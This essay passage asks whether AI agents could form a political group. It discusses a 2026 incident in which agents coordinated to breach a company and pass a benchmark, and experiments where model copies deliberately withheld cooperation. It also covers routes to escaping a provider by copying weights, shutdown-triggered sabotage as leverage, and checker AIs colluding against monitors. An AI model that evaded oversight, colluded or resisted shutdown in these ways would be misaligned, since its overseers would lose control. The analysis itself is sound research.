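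The records were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read them. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they warn that it may have made the agents look better organised than they were. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the accounts of why the agents acted.

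### What the agents had in common

The agents on the board come closer to the rising-group model than the isolated airline agents of the earlier examples do. In Young's terms, they had stopped being a series and become a group, because they recognised that they shared a situation, though a very unusual one, and acted on it.

About 95% of the agents ran on one model, a research system that OpenAI described as highly persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI. Agents running on two different models therefore worked together, but both models came from the same developer. One researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some circumstances and may have mistaken requests on the board for instructions. METR didn't examine this possibility. If the researcher is right, much of what looked like solidarity was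 behavior learned in training.

Many of the agents also had a task that couldn't be done. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken into in the way the instructions require. The agents' impossible tasks weren't a result of their being AI agents, and tens of thousands of other agents, many with tasks they could solve, never appeared on the board. The agents on the board were less like a social class than like the few students in an exam hall who find that their question has no answer and start passing notes. Those students have a strong common interest in helping each other, but only until the exam ends.

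Workers share a class position because they will keep needing a wage, whoever employs them. A miner's son could expect to face the same owners as his father, which was a reason to build lasting organisations such as unions and parties. The July agents had a common position only while the test ran, and they didn't ask for anything that would have outlasted it. None of the motives in the table concerns how people treat AI systems. The agents wanted a pass mark, a goal OpenAI had set for them, and were prepared to break its rules to get it.

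One could object that class movements often started in small, temporary disputes like this one. English workers combined in single trades and towns, over a particular wage cut, long before anyone spoke for the working class. This is a good reason not to dismiss the incident as politically irrelevant. Within days, and with no leader at the start, agents had created offices, rules and a division of labour, and free riding did not stop them. If many copies ever had a lasting common position, it would be surprising if they could not organise around it. But the incident does not show whether they would have such a position, or whether agents with different developers and principals would join them.

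### Groups of agents that failed

In controlled experiments, groups of AI agents have often done much worse. The experiment in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) is the most relevant because it removes the free-rider problem. Ten copies of one model played for 20 rounds. Between them they held 100 pieces of information, and every agent always had two tasks that each needed four pieces. Agents could ask each other for the pieces they lacked. An agent lost nothing by sending a piece, since it kept the piece too. All ten had instructions to cooperate and to maximise the revenue of the whole system.

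A simple program that always asked, always answered and always handed in finished work completed 204 tasks on average. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 161, copies of OpenAI's o3-mini 103, and copies of o3, a more capable model than o3-mini, only 34. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. o3 reached 95% of the best possible result when the program answered every request, but only 15% when the program made all the requests and o3 had only to answer them. o3 therefore knew how to do the work, but its copies were not sending one another what they needed. Judging by their private reasoning, they often withheld it deliberately.

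None of them gained anything by withholding. An agent that cared only about its own result had no reason to prefer either sending or withholding, while one that cared about the group's result, as the instructions required, would have sent everything. So telling copies to value the common result doesn't guarantee that they will act accordingly. A small bonus for each piece sent made the withholding models much more cooperative. The bonus is what Olson called a selective incentive, and it worked even though the agents lost nothing by sending.

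Other experiments have found more familiar failures. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), which used a public goods game like the one Long and Teplica adapted, models built to reason at length often kept their points for themselves, while ordinary chat models largely cooperated. People in such games tend to start out generous and give less in later rounds. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites an earlier test in which most groups of agents used up a renewable resource they could have sustained. In *CooperBench* (2026), coding agents often didn't do what they had told their partners they would, or misjudged what their partners were doing, so being able to talk didn't improve their joint work.

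Differences between the models may explain part of the contrast with July. Yadav and colleagues tested systems released in 2025 or earlier, while the highly persistent model was newer and may have had more training in collaboration. Even among the systems they tested, scores ranged from 6% to 79% of the best possible. This suggests that the ability to act together depends on how a developer trains a model, and that copies don't have it merely because they are copies.

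The two kinds of evidence also cover different agents. Yadav and colleagues put every copy into the group and measured what all of them did. METR studied only the agents that used the board, about 1,200 out of tens of thousands, and so left out any that never found it or found it and moved on. Studying only the agents that took part can make the whole group look more united than it is.

The tasks differed as well. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished joint efforts that depend on the best contribution from those that depend on the worst. A search for a lost child succeeds if any one searcher finds her, but a dyke around an island fails if any stretch is too low. The July agents were mostly searching. When one found something useful, it could tell the rest, so it hardly mattered that others were duplicating work or quarrelling. The o3 copies' work was more like maintaining a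 dyke, since an agent that lacked one piece of information couldn't finish its task until someone sent it.

A rising group sometimes acts politically by searching for something, such as a weak point in a law. But the threats that win new rules, such as a strike or a revolt, usually need a large share of the members to act at the same time. If half of the airline's 5,000 agents stopped rebooking passengers, the other half would keep working while the airline started replacements.

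## What power AI agents hold of their own

If AI agents are a rising group, they must have lasting de facto power that their principals can't take back at will. The English merchants had such power because even if one king treated them badly, the next still needed their ships and money. AI agents might get it from property, withholding their work, leaving, or force. But an airline that can start replacement agents within seconds has little reason to bargain with agents that stop work.

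### Money and contracts in other people's names

A working agent may use an email address, a payment card with a spending limit, passwords to company systems and a computing budget. A person or company holds each of these in its own name and can revoke it. Agents also make contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviews the terms. The contract binds the people or companies that use the agents.

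In a case that ended in 2024, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot on its website was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, and he had taken the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument, which would have left him with a claim against a program with no money, and ordered the airline to pay him.

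People can benefit from property they don't legally own. Roman law let a slave run a business with a fund called the *peculium*, which belonged to his master, who could take it back at any time. Masters often left it alone because this made slaves work harder, and some slaves saved enough to buy their freedom. An AI agent with a budget is in much the same legal position. But a slave could save over many years, whereas the session of an agent that rebooks flights ends within the hour, and the airline keeps any unspent budget.

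Cryptocurrency comes closest to letting an agent hold money without a human name on the account. Anyone with a wallet's secret key can spend what is in it without proving their identity. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on social media, though its creator, Andy Ayrey, looked after the wallet. Even if an agent kept the key to itself, the key would be on somebody's computer, and the owner could usually read it or switch the machine off.

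### Refusing to work

Workers without property have often relied on strikes. A strike's strength depends on what the employer would lose before replacing the strikers.

Suppose the airline's rebooking agents save it £70 million a year, and moving the work to another developer's model would cost £2 million, including a few days of disruption. If every copy of version 4 refused to work until the airline supported some new law, the airline would give up at most £2 million to satisfy them, even though AI agents save it £70 million a year. If every model that could do the job refused in the same way, the airline could lose the full £70 million, or whatever it would cost to go back to human staff. Refusal would then be a real source of power, but it would need agreement between models from rival developers.

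Replacing a system can also cost far more than £2 million. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes how organisations redesign their procedures around an AI system's outputs and train staff to work with it, until removing it becomes highly disruptive and building on it is easier than imagining work without it. This makes it hard to get rid of AI systems altogether, though replacing version 4 with version 5 is easier.

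Agents are also in a worse position than strikers in some ways. Striking miners had to eat, so their strikes often lasted only as long as their savings. An agent needs a computer even to keep refusing work, and the employer usually pays for that computer. The developer can also retrain the model until it stops refusing.

Agents could instead hold back effort without announcing it, as the copies of o3 did when they failed to send one another information. An airline can't replace its agents for slacking it hasn't noticed, but it also won't make a concession that it doesn't know anyone wants. Hidden slacking could therefore do a lot of damage without pressuring anyone to change a law.

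### Leaving and doing damage

After the Black Death killed a third or more of the English population in 1348 and 1349, the surviving labourers could leave a lord who paid badly for one who paid better. In 1351 Parliament tried to hold wages at their old level, but many labourers left anyway.

An agent can't easily leave its provider. The software that gives it tools and memory might fit on a laptop, but it is useless without the model, which usually runs on the provider's computers, so an agent would have to copy the weights to become independent. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which would take a little over two hours to transfer at one gigabit per second. The agent would then need hardware to run on. If suitable hardware rented for $25 an hour, the agent would have to earn about $219,000 a year to cover the rent, and it would need an account to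 pay from. In the experiments by Potter and colleagues, the models that moved a peer's weights didn't have to find a host or pay rent.

Some developers publish their models' weights. Thousands of people may then have the files, so nobody can recall them or shut the model down everywhere. This gives the model a kind of security that no single agent has, because whoever owns the machine an agent runs on can shut that agent down.

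Agents might also use force. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues write that AI systems could exert physical power through robots and control over physical equipment. The agents of July 2026 broke into another company without either, but their models ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them.

Force can win new rules only if those who use it survive the ruler's response, as the poor do in Acemoglu and Robinson's game. If an agent damages a system and its principal then shuts it down, nobody needs to offer it anything afterwards. An agent could get round this by preparing damage that its shutdown would trigger. Davis Lu, a programmer at an American company, hid code in its systems that would lock out other users if the company ever disabled his account. The company did so in 2019, and thousands of users lost access. If an agent did the same and told its principal, the threat would protect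 it from being shut down. Lu had kept his code secret, so it won him no concessions, and in 2025 a court sentenced him to four years in prison.

### Agents as their owners' capital

AI agents with no power of their own could still add to the power of whoever commands them. On this view they are capital, like looms or lorries, and it would be a mistake to ask what they want from the constitution.

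In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) discuss how AI agents could divide people. They fear that "agentic capital", meaning AI systems that can manage complex business processes on their own, will speed up the shift of national income from workers to owners. People may also differ in whether they have an agent, how good it is, and how many they have. In a rent dispute, for example, a landlord might have five hundred good agents drafting letters and searching for precedents, while each tenant has a single free one. Sharp and colleagues cite studies in which a capable corporate agent consistently outperformed a weaker consumer agent in negotiations. Neither agent keeps any of the money, so the company gains and the customer loses.

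They also think cheap agents could help people who have little, for instance by claiming benefits on their behalf, and that a small firm with good agents could do work that once took a large staff. Either way, the agents change how power is distributed among people. Sharp and colleagues point out that banks, cloud providers and software platforms control the systems agents act through, and can enable or disable what agents do for different users. Even a very capable agent can't buy anything without access to a payment system.

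Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) apply this view to the state in *AI-Enabled Coups*. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers, police and officials, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991, officers of a KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle. The head of a government or company might have AI workers loyal only to him. Someone might secretly train such loyalty into systems that other people rely on. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves.

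The forum post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* predicts that rival developers, and eventually published models, will catch up with Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at attacking computer systems. The post argues that a smaller group than before could then disrupt a country's digital infrastructure at a well-chosen moment. Holding the country afterwards would take far more work, though Davidson and colleagues expect AI systems to do that work.

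This is the strongest case for regarding agents as instruments, because it connects their obedience to their lack of power. The officers of 1991 mattered because they could refuse orders. If agents obeyed reliably, their commander would be more powerful than any ruler who depended on people, and the agents would have no power at all. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups. Such refusals might stop a dictator, but whoever controls the training could remove them, so they would be a safeguard rather than a power the agents held themselves.

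The weak point of the case is the assumption that agents will keep obeying. Agents have already disobeyed instructions, and some earlier rulers wrongly believed they had solved the problem of loyalty.

### The slave soldiers of Egypt

In the thirteenth century, the sultans of Egypt and Syria bought boys, mostly Kipchak Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, and had them converted to Islam and trained as soldiers in barracks. These boys, called mamluks, learned to regard the sultan as their father and one another as brothers. After training they received their freedom, a post and often income from land. Sultans preferred them to freeborn soldiers, who had families of their own to put first.

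For a long time the mamluks strengthened their owners, as the view of agents as capital would predict. *The Enigma of the Baḥrīyah* (Lev, 2023) describes how Sultan al-Kamil used them against his own commanders. Some commanders plotted against him in 1220, while he was fighting the Fifth Crusade, and he bought them off with money and more income from land. The next year, after the crusaders had left, he exiled the plotters and gave the income to his mamluks.

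Al-Kamil's son al-Salih Ayyub bought many more mamluks and formed a regiment called the Bahriyya, with barracks on an island in the Nile. He died in November 1249 while fighting another crusade. His son Turanshah arrived in February 1250 to succeed him and began promoting his own followers over his father's mamluks, who killed him in early May. After a decade of plots and short reigns, Baybars, a commander of the Bahriyya, became sultan in 1260, and mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

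The mamluks had arms and had just helped to defeat the crusaders. Turanshah still needed them because the crusaders held the port of Damietta, and he was living in the same camp as the men he was pushing aside. Their loyalty had been to al-Salih and did not pass to his heir. They also had property, because by then they were free men living on the income from their land.

Historians have often added that years together in barracks gave the mamluks a strong group identity. Lev doubts this, at least for the Bahriyya, which he calls a small corps that lacked cohesion and eventually dispersed. Some of al-Salih's military slaves had deserted him when he lost Damascus, long before the coup. In 1254 Aybak, another of al-Salih's mamluks and by then the ruler, had the leader of the Bahriyya killed, and many of its members fled. If Lev is right, a group can take power without being very united, if it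 is armed and near a weak ruler at the right time. Evidence that AI agents quarrel and work at cross purposes would then be less reassuring than it seems.

However, an army could cancel an AI agent's passwords from another country, whereas Turanshah could not dismiss his father's officers from a safe distance. Agents would be harder to dismiss if they were running air defences during an attack and no other system could take over in time. This power would last only until the attack ended or the army had a spare system ready.

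The mamluks' rule lasted because they also controlled who replaced them. Their sons were freeborn Muslims and normally couldn't become mamluks, so the army always needed new boys from abroad. Before the coup, a sultan's best protection against an unreliable regiment was his supply of replacements. Afterward, mamluks bought and trained the recruits themselves. AI agents would be in a similar position if they did most of the training of the next version and nobody checked it closely. They could then pass on their goals, and a principal would gain nothing by replacing version 4 with version 5.

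### Managers who own nothing

James Burnham, an American philosopher who had recently left the Trotskyist movement, argued in *The Managerial Revolution* (1941) that a group could come to rule without the swords or land that the mamluks had. He thought that managers, such as production executives and plant superintendents, were replacing capitalists as the ruling class. He defined a ruling class as a group that has special control over access to the means of production and gets preferential treatment when the products are shared out. Owning the means of production was one way to meet this definition. Managers would meet it by controlling the state, which would own the factories.

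Burnham compared the managers' rise to that of the capitalists, who had spent centuries bringing trade and production under their control inside feudal society. Feudal law forbade much of what the capitalists did, such as lending at interest, but in practice they could do enough of it to build up their control. By the time the feudal lords tried to fight back, it was almost too late to stop them. Burnham thought workers could not rise the same way, because they controlled no part of production and their unions took capitalism for granted.

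By this comparison, AI agents look more like the early capitalists than like workers. Each firm that lets agents choose its suppliers or schedule its factories adds to the share of production that agents direct, and existing rules permit this. But agents direct a factory only while its owner lets them, whereas an early capitalist could usually keep his workshop even if his customers disliked him.

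Burnham also called the "struggle for power" a metaphor. He wrote that the managers had never met to decide on a bid for power, and that most of the people fighting on their side would believe they were fighting for something else. He thought the effects of people's actions mattered more than whether they intended them. If he was right, AI agents could become a ruling class without loyalty or a common plan, as long as they ended up controlling production and receiving a special share of the results. Doubts about whether they have loyalty or a common plan would then matter much less.

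His prediction did not hold up well, however. His main example was the Soviet Union, where he argued that managers and party functionaries had political power, de facto control of production and a privileged share of its output, according to Global Policy Journal's *James Burnham’s managerialism eighty years later*. But the party leaders had final authority. During the purges of 1937 and 1938, Stalin's police arrested and shot many factory directors, and being hard to replace did not protect them. *James Burnham 1905–87* concludes that fears of a "dictatorship of the managers" proved groundless, though it adds that the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 revived his questions about power and responsibility in very large organisations.

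Managers have gained the most independence in companies with thousands of small shareholders, none of whom has much reason to watch closely. The managers' expertise contributes less to this independence than the owners' inattention does. AI agents could also gain independence from inattention, since people use them largely so that they don't have to attend to the work themselves. A firm might let its agents choose suppliers for years without checking why they favour one over another.

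Agents lack the manager's other advantages. A good manager can take her knowledge to a competitor, while an agent's notes stay with the firm, which can give them to a new agent. Managers also used their discretion to obtain salaries and shares, which they kept when they left. The nearest equivalent for an agent would be computing time. An agent that allocated a data centre's capacity would begin to meet both parts of Burnham's definition if it kept reserving more for itself and its copies and nobody stopped it.

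### Dependence on AI systems

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think some AI systems have already become a fourth "societal actor", alongside people, the state and enterprises. They call this claim "functional, not ontological", meaning it concerns how AI systems operate in society and doesn't require them to be persons or conscious. By their test, something is an actor if others must organise their behaviour around it and treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and can't easily bypass or override it. When a bank freezes a customer's account because a fraud-detection system has flagged it, the customer has to deal with the system's decision. They exclude markets, which affect everyone but have no identifiable centre that makes decisions.

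The test describes well what it is like to be subject to such a system, but a system can pass it without holding power. Drivers organise their behaviour around a traffic light, treat red as an order and can't easily avoid it, yet the power belongs to the city that installed it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues could reply that a traffic light lacks other qualities they look for, such as drawing on vast amounts of data and working in ways that even its designers can't fully interpret. Those qualities make a system harder to predict or argue with, but the city could still remove a traffic light that had them.

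Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' examples show how differently AI systems and rising groups respond to opposition. Amazon found that its recruiting tool marked down applications containing the word "women's", and scrapped it. In August 2020 the British government used an algorithm to grade students whose exams it had cancelled, then abandoned it within days when the public objected. American hospitals used an algorithm that underestimated the needs of Black patients, and its designers could correct this only by changing what it measured. None of these systems defended its position. They are a weak guide to what agents might do, however, because none was an agent with tools and a long task. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues conclude that AI's legitimacy is "entirely derivative", borrowed from the people and institutions that design, use and rely on it.

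People can depend on something that has no power over them. A city needs its water pipes, but the power belongs to the company that owns them, or to the engineers if only they know how to restart the supply. If an economy depended on AI agents, power would belong to whoever could decide whether the agents kept working. At present, that means the developers, the cloud companies and the firms that use the agents. If these groups lost the ability to stop or replace the agents, the power would pass to the agents themselves.

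It can be hard to tell from outside whether an institution can't give up an AI system or won't. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe a fraud-detection system at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions that wrongly flagged around 200,000 legitimate benefit claims. Claimants had no meaningful way to contest the results because frontline staff relied on the system too. Public criticism led the department to pause parts of the system, but it kept using the approach behind it. This was the department's choice, so the department still held the power, though that made little difference to claimants.

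## Whether the sides would be humans against AIs

A group can have shared interests, loyal members and power of its own and still not form one side in politics. In imperial Germany, many Catholic workers voted for the same party as Catholic employers and landowners, because they agreed about churches and schools. When conflicts divide people differently, opponents in one may be allies in another. The sociologist Edward Ross argued in 1920 that a society with a dozen such conflicts is in less danger of violence than one split along a single line.

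The argument that AI agents are a rising group assumes that the main political division will be between agents and humans. Where the division falls depends partly on the issue. If a parliament debated cheap electricity for data centres, agents that wanted more computing would share an interest with cloud companies and builders' unions against households with high power bills. If it debated a law requiring AI systems to always accept being shut down, most people might be on one side and many agents on the other. The assumption holds only if issues like shutdown come to outweigh the others.

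### Short people, tall people and blond people

In 2009 Robin Hanson asked his law and economics students what sort of future robots they would want. Most wanted weak, vulnerable ones with lower status than people. Hanson thought they should choose the way someone forced to emigrate would choose a country. An emigrant looks for people who have useful things to trade and a law that keeps them from robbing her, not for people who are stupid and sickly or who give the right answers to a survey of values. Once robots could do everything better than people, the choice would be more like choosing where to retire, because a retiree has little to sell and depends on other people respecting her savings. Hanson thought robots would respect people's savings if they used the same law to keep the peace among themselves.

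Hanson's readers wanted to know why such robots wouldn't exterminate people. He answered the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, partly with a passage from his 1994 essay. He argued that short people could perhaps kill all the tall people tonight if they could coordinate, but the blond people might be next, and many short people are blond. Short people also have tall friends. Everyone belongs to some minority, so everyone has reason to fear the first expulsion, because it makes the next one easier. A well-integrated minority can also hear of the plan early, retaliate, or suggest another victim. Hanson concludes that robots which became powerful gradually, and under our law, would have no more reason to exterminate people than people now have to exterminate retirees.

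The Substack writer guive, in *The case for AI property rights*, makes a similar argument about Alaska. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and seize everything Alaskans own, which is worth about a trillion dollars. He thinks they don't mainly because nobody's property would then be safe, and the economy would collapse. AI systems that owned property would have the same reason to leave human property alone.

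This protection works only if an AI system could imagine being the next target. Robbing Alaska would worry Hawaii, but a rule that only AI systems may own property would not obviously threaten any AI system. guive asks why the division should fall there, when it could equally fall between mixed coalitions of people and AI systems. He points out that most divisions, even natural ones, never lead to war, and he finds the values of leading models closer to his own than the average person's are. He expects the line between humans and AIs to matter more if a powerful and separate society of AI systems appears suddenly, or if people deny AI systems all rights. His example is Haiti, where a slave revolt succeeded and Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the remaining French in 1804. Even there the line was not simply one of colour, since Dessalines spared Polish soldiers who had deserted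 the French army, and the constitution of 1805 recognised them as Haitians.

Hanson's argument has less historical support than he suggests. A reader commented under his post that genocide is hardly rare. German Jews before 1933 were highly integrated. They owned businesses, served in the army, and many had Christian relatives by marriage. Integration makes an attack more harmful to the attackers, as Hanson says, but a government willing to accept that harm can organise the attack and choose the next victims.

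### Bargains that leave humans out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned since the early 2000s that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks superintelligent AIs would cooperate with each other and not with humans, whatever their goals. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he imagines twenty such systems with twenty different goals and calls this the obvious outcome. He argues that they could make binding bargains by examining one another's code, which people can't reason about reliably.

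The economist and computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) how code can make a promise binding without a court to enforce it. Two players each submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma for them, and each program can read the other's text. If both players submit the same program, one that cooperates when the other program's text is identical to its own and betrays otherwise, both programs cooperate. Neither player can gain by secretly changing a line, because the other program would detect the change and betray.

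Yudkowsky applies this kind of reasoning to the common safety proposal of having one AI system check another's work. Suppose the designer of microscopic machinery secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and its checker secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approved its designs. If the checker could verify this commitment, it would approve them. The two systems need only be able to make a deal that people can't join. They can do this without a common interest in Wright's sense or any loyalty to each other, so most of the doubts about whether AI agents resemble a class don't affect Yudkowsky's argument.

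Yudkowsky's argument is harder to apply to present systems. guive objects that neural networks are opaque even to themselves and resemble brains more than software whose behaviour someone can prove. *AGI Ruin* itself says that nobody knows what GPT-3 is thinking, partly because its matrices are opaque. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that he means far more capable systems, which would need only good estimates of what the others would do. But a commitment also has to last, and a designer AI that could prove its intentions would still have trouble promising half the universe if its developer could retrain it later.

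AI systems might instead build what guive calls a treaty bot, a new system that the parties design together to enforce their agreement. He thinks this would reduce the problem without removing it, because one party could hide a weakness in the bot, and a less sophisticated party might be unable to inspect it. Bargaining can also fail when each side has reason to conceal how strong it is. Such obstacles often lead to wars between human states, though they don't prevent every deal. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, European powers that had fought each other and would do so again agreed on rules for claiming African territory, though they couldn't read each other's minds. No African ruler took part. Hanson could answer that his argument relies on common law and a dense network of trade, which Africans and Europeans did not share.

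### How to make collusion hard

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks people could use very capable systems without letting them collude. He insists that this depends on how people arrange the work, not on limiting how intelligent the systems are. Roughly, he would use many systems that differ in their training and knowledge, give them bounded tasks without lasting memory, restrict their contact, and reward them for finding faults in each other's answers. A system checking a machine's design has little basis for a deal with the designer if it doesn't know who the designer is, whether other checkers will see the design, or whether it will ever meet the designer again.

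Adding checkers can help because a flaw stays hidden only if all of them let it through. If each of ten checkers would miss or ignore a flaw half the time, independently of the others, all ten would let through about one flawed design in a thousand. If the ten are copies that always decide alike, they would let through half the flawed designs, the same as one checker. Yudkowsky's disagreement with Drexler is therefore largely about whether systems would remain different from each other as they became more capable. Yudkowsky thinks any group of sufficiently intelligent agents could probably behave as a single agent.

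Current evidence on this is only indirect. The critic in the experiments by Potter and colleagues also checked another AI's work, and some critics inflated the marks without striking any bargain. A shared disposition can therefore have some of the effects that Yudkowsky expects from a contract. Giving the checkers opposing roles might not remove this disposition, and models from different developers may have acquired it from similar training data. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had nearly everything Drexler would deny them, including a shared message board, days of contact and the freedom to act on what they learned. His original claim concerned "oracles", systems that only answer questions, whereas companies mostly want agents that do things, remember them and talk to other agents.

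### Who expels whom

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), by Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, offers a way to test both arguments. In their model, each player has a known amount of power. Any group with more than half of the remaining players' power can expel the others, who get nothing. The players who remain share a fixed prize in proportion to their power. Nobody can make a binding promise, so a group that has just expelled others may then expel some of its own members. A coalition is safe only if no part of it could expel the rest and then be safe itself.

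Suppose three players have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two could expel the third, because together they hold more than half of the total power. But the stronger of the two would then hold more than half of what remained (4 out of 7, for example) and would expel its partner. The weaker member of each possible pair foresees this and refuses to join, so all three stay. This is a numerical version of Hanson's point about short and blond people. If humans have a power of 3 and two AI systems have 4 and 5, humans are safe because the weaker AI system would be expelled next if it helped the stronger one expel them.

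Suppose the two AI systems can make binding promises to each other, as Yudkowsky expects, and humans can't take part. Together the AI systems have 9 of the 12 units of power, and they expel the humans. This raises the weaker one's share of the prize from 33% to 44% and the stronger one's from 42% to 56%. But if humans could also make and check such promises, each AI system would do better with humans as its partner, since a weaker partner takes a smaller share. The AI system with 4 units would get 57% with humans and 44% with the other AI system. So in this example humans lose because they can't make or check the promises.

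With powers of 3, 3 and 4, the result is different even without promises. The two equal players have 6 of the 10 units, so they can expel the third. Neither then has more than half of the 6, so neither can expel the other. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin exclude such ties by assuming that no two groups have exactly equal power, so the example extends their model. If one of the equals had 3.1, it could later expel the other, so the other would not join it against the third player and all three would stay together. Exact ties are unlikely among human factions, but two copies of a model running on identical computers might come very close to one.

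In games with more players, the sides can divide along almost any line. When several coalitions would be safe, the model predicts that the one with the least total power will form, because its members get the largest shares.

| Humans' power | AI systems' powers | Who remains |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 and 5 | Everyone |
| 4 | 3 and 3 (a tie) | Both AI systems |
| 2 | 10 and 11 | Everyone |
| 2 | 10 and 13 | The stronger AI system alone |
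| 3 | 20, 21 and 22 | Humans and the two weaker AI systems |
| 1 | 20, 22 and 25 | All three AI systems |

In the fifth row, the three AI systems could safely expel the humans. But the two weaker ones do better by keeping the humans and expelling the strongest, because they then share the prize with a partner of 3 instead of one of 22. This fails in the last row, where the coalition would be 1, 20 and 22. The gap between the two AI systems is now larger than the humans' total power, so the system with 22 would have more than half the power and would expel the others. In this model, very weak humans can survive, but only while they have enough power to tip the balance between rivals.

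The third and fourth rows show how quickly that can end. One AI system grows from 11 to 13 while nothing else changes, and it can then expel everyone else. Hanson expects AI systems to gain power gradually, but in this model gradual growth produces an abrupt change once one player has more than half the power.

Making expulsion harder doesn't necessarily help the weak either. The model allows thresholds above half. If a group needed 60% of the power to expel someone, the players with 4 and 5 could safely join to expel the player with 3. Neither could then expel the other, because even the stronger would hold only 5 of the remaining 9, or 56%.

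The model leaves out much that favours Hanson, above all that expulsions destroy wealth. Its prize stays the same size however many players are left, whereas robbing Alaska would destroy much of the wealth to be shared. It also assumes that everyone foresees the next expulsion, which people often don't. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev helped Stalin to sideline Trotsky in the mid-1920s. Stalin then joined Nikolai Bukharin against them, and removed Bukharin in 1929.

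### Divide and rule

A ruler can also prevent a coalition by keeping potential partners from trusting each other. In *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (2004), Acemoglu, Robinson and Thierry Verdier try to explain how Mobutu Sese Seko in Zaire and Rafael Trujillo in the Dominican Republic stayed in power for decades while robbing nearly everyone.

Suppose two regions, East and West, each produce 100 a year, and the ruler normally takes 50 from each. Together they could remove him. If East proposes a revolt, the ruler offers West a tax-free year and a single payment for staying out. Removing him would also give West a tax-free year, so the payment has to exceed the value to West of saving 50 in every later year. Suppose West values those later savings at 100 today. The ruler can seize 80 from East and add 30 from a mine he owns, so he offers 110 and West accepts. East can foresee this and never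 proposes the revolt, so the ruler keeps taxing both regions without paying the bribe. He would fall if he had no mine, because he could offer only 80, or if West were patient enough to value its later savings at 200.

If one AI agent proposed a joint refusal to work, its owner could promise the others more computing time to keep them working. This should work best on systems whose goals don't extend far into the future. A system that wanted as many paperclips as possible over millions of years would be willing to wait for a larger reward, and a human owner could hardly outbid another AI system that credibly offered it half the universe. In 2026, owners seldom need bribes because they can replace an agent that refuses.

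Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1920), the play that introduced the word "robot", includes a plan to divide and rule machines. Its robots are artificial workers made of flesh-like material, and a single island factory sells them all over the world. When the manager, Domin, learns that robots have begun to organise, he plans to build a factory in every country. The new robots will differ in colour and language, and people will teach them to hate robots of any other make so that they can never unite. But the existing robots are all of one make, and they revolt together before he can carry out the plan. They spare only Alquist, a builder who works with his hands as they do.

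Rival companies have built today's AI models separately, without any such plan, but the models differ less than Domin wanted. They speak the same languages, and the larger ones had similar preferences in the tests by Mazeika and colleagues. Domin's scheme is also dangerous, since robots that hate each other would be easy to send to war. Drexler wants AI systems to have different knowledge and tasks, which could make collusion harder without making them hate each other.

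### The human side

Humans themselves might draw the line between humans and AIs. Hanson (2023), in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, says that people readily "other" AIs, partly from prejudice against metal minds and partly from fear of change. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs this criticism in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, people who worry about AI fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill and steal, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson thinks both expectations are false, so he sees no good reason for the additional fear. Whoever is right, a widespread belief that all AIs belong to one foreign side would affect the laws people made, and AI agents with quite different goals might then have the same reason to oppose those laws.

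People are divided about AI, however. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but many AI policy specialists attacked it. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the start of an identity-based conflict between people who worry most about AI's present harms and people who worry most about powerful future systems. *AI Risks* (2023) also finds "deeply divided factions" behind the public warnings, some motivated by potential business revenue. Many people, such as owners of AI companies and the users who protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, also have reasons to take an AI system's side.

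Automation can divide people further because it affects them at different times. In 2022 some digital artists saw image generators as an urgent threat, while others pointed out that the pictures were poor and decided to wait. The pictures improved greatly within a year, and many artists lost work.

People whose jobs will be automated later may have little reason to help those losing theirs now. Suppose that illustrators are losing their jobs now and accountants will lose theirs in five years. The accountants could join the illustrators' campaign at a cost of 1, which would raise the chance of a law protecting both trades from 20% to 50%. The law would be worth 5 to them, so joining is worth 1.5, more than it costs. If they count a benefit five years away at half its value, joining is worth only 0.75 and they stay out. They also stay out if they think the campaign is hopeless, or that nobody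 will ever automate accounting. When they need help five years later, there may be few illustrators left to ask. Mobutu had to threaten one group and be ready to pay another, but here impatience and misplaced confidence divide people without threats or payments.

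## Whether new rules need a new group behind them

In 1822 the British Parliament made it a crime to beat cattle or horses cruelly. Richard Martin, an Irish landowner, pushed the law through with the help of other people who hated cruelty. Rules can change in favour of beings that make no demands and have no political power, so laws that favoured AI systems would not prove that AI agents had become a rising group.

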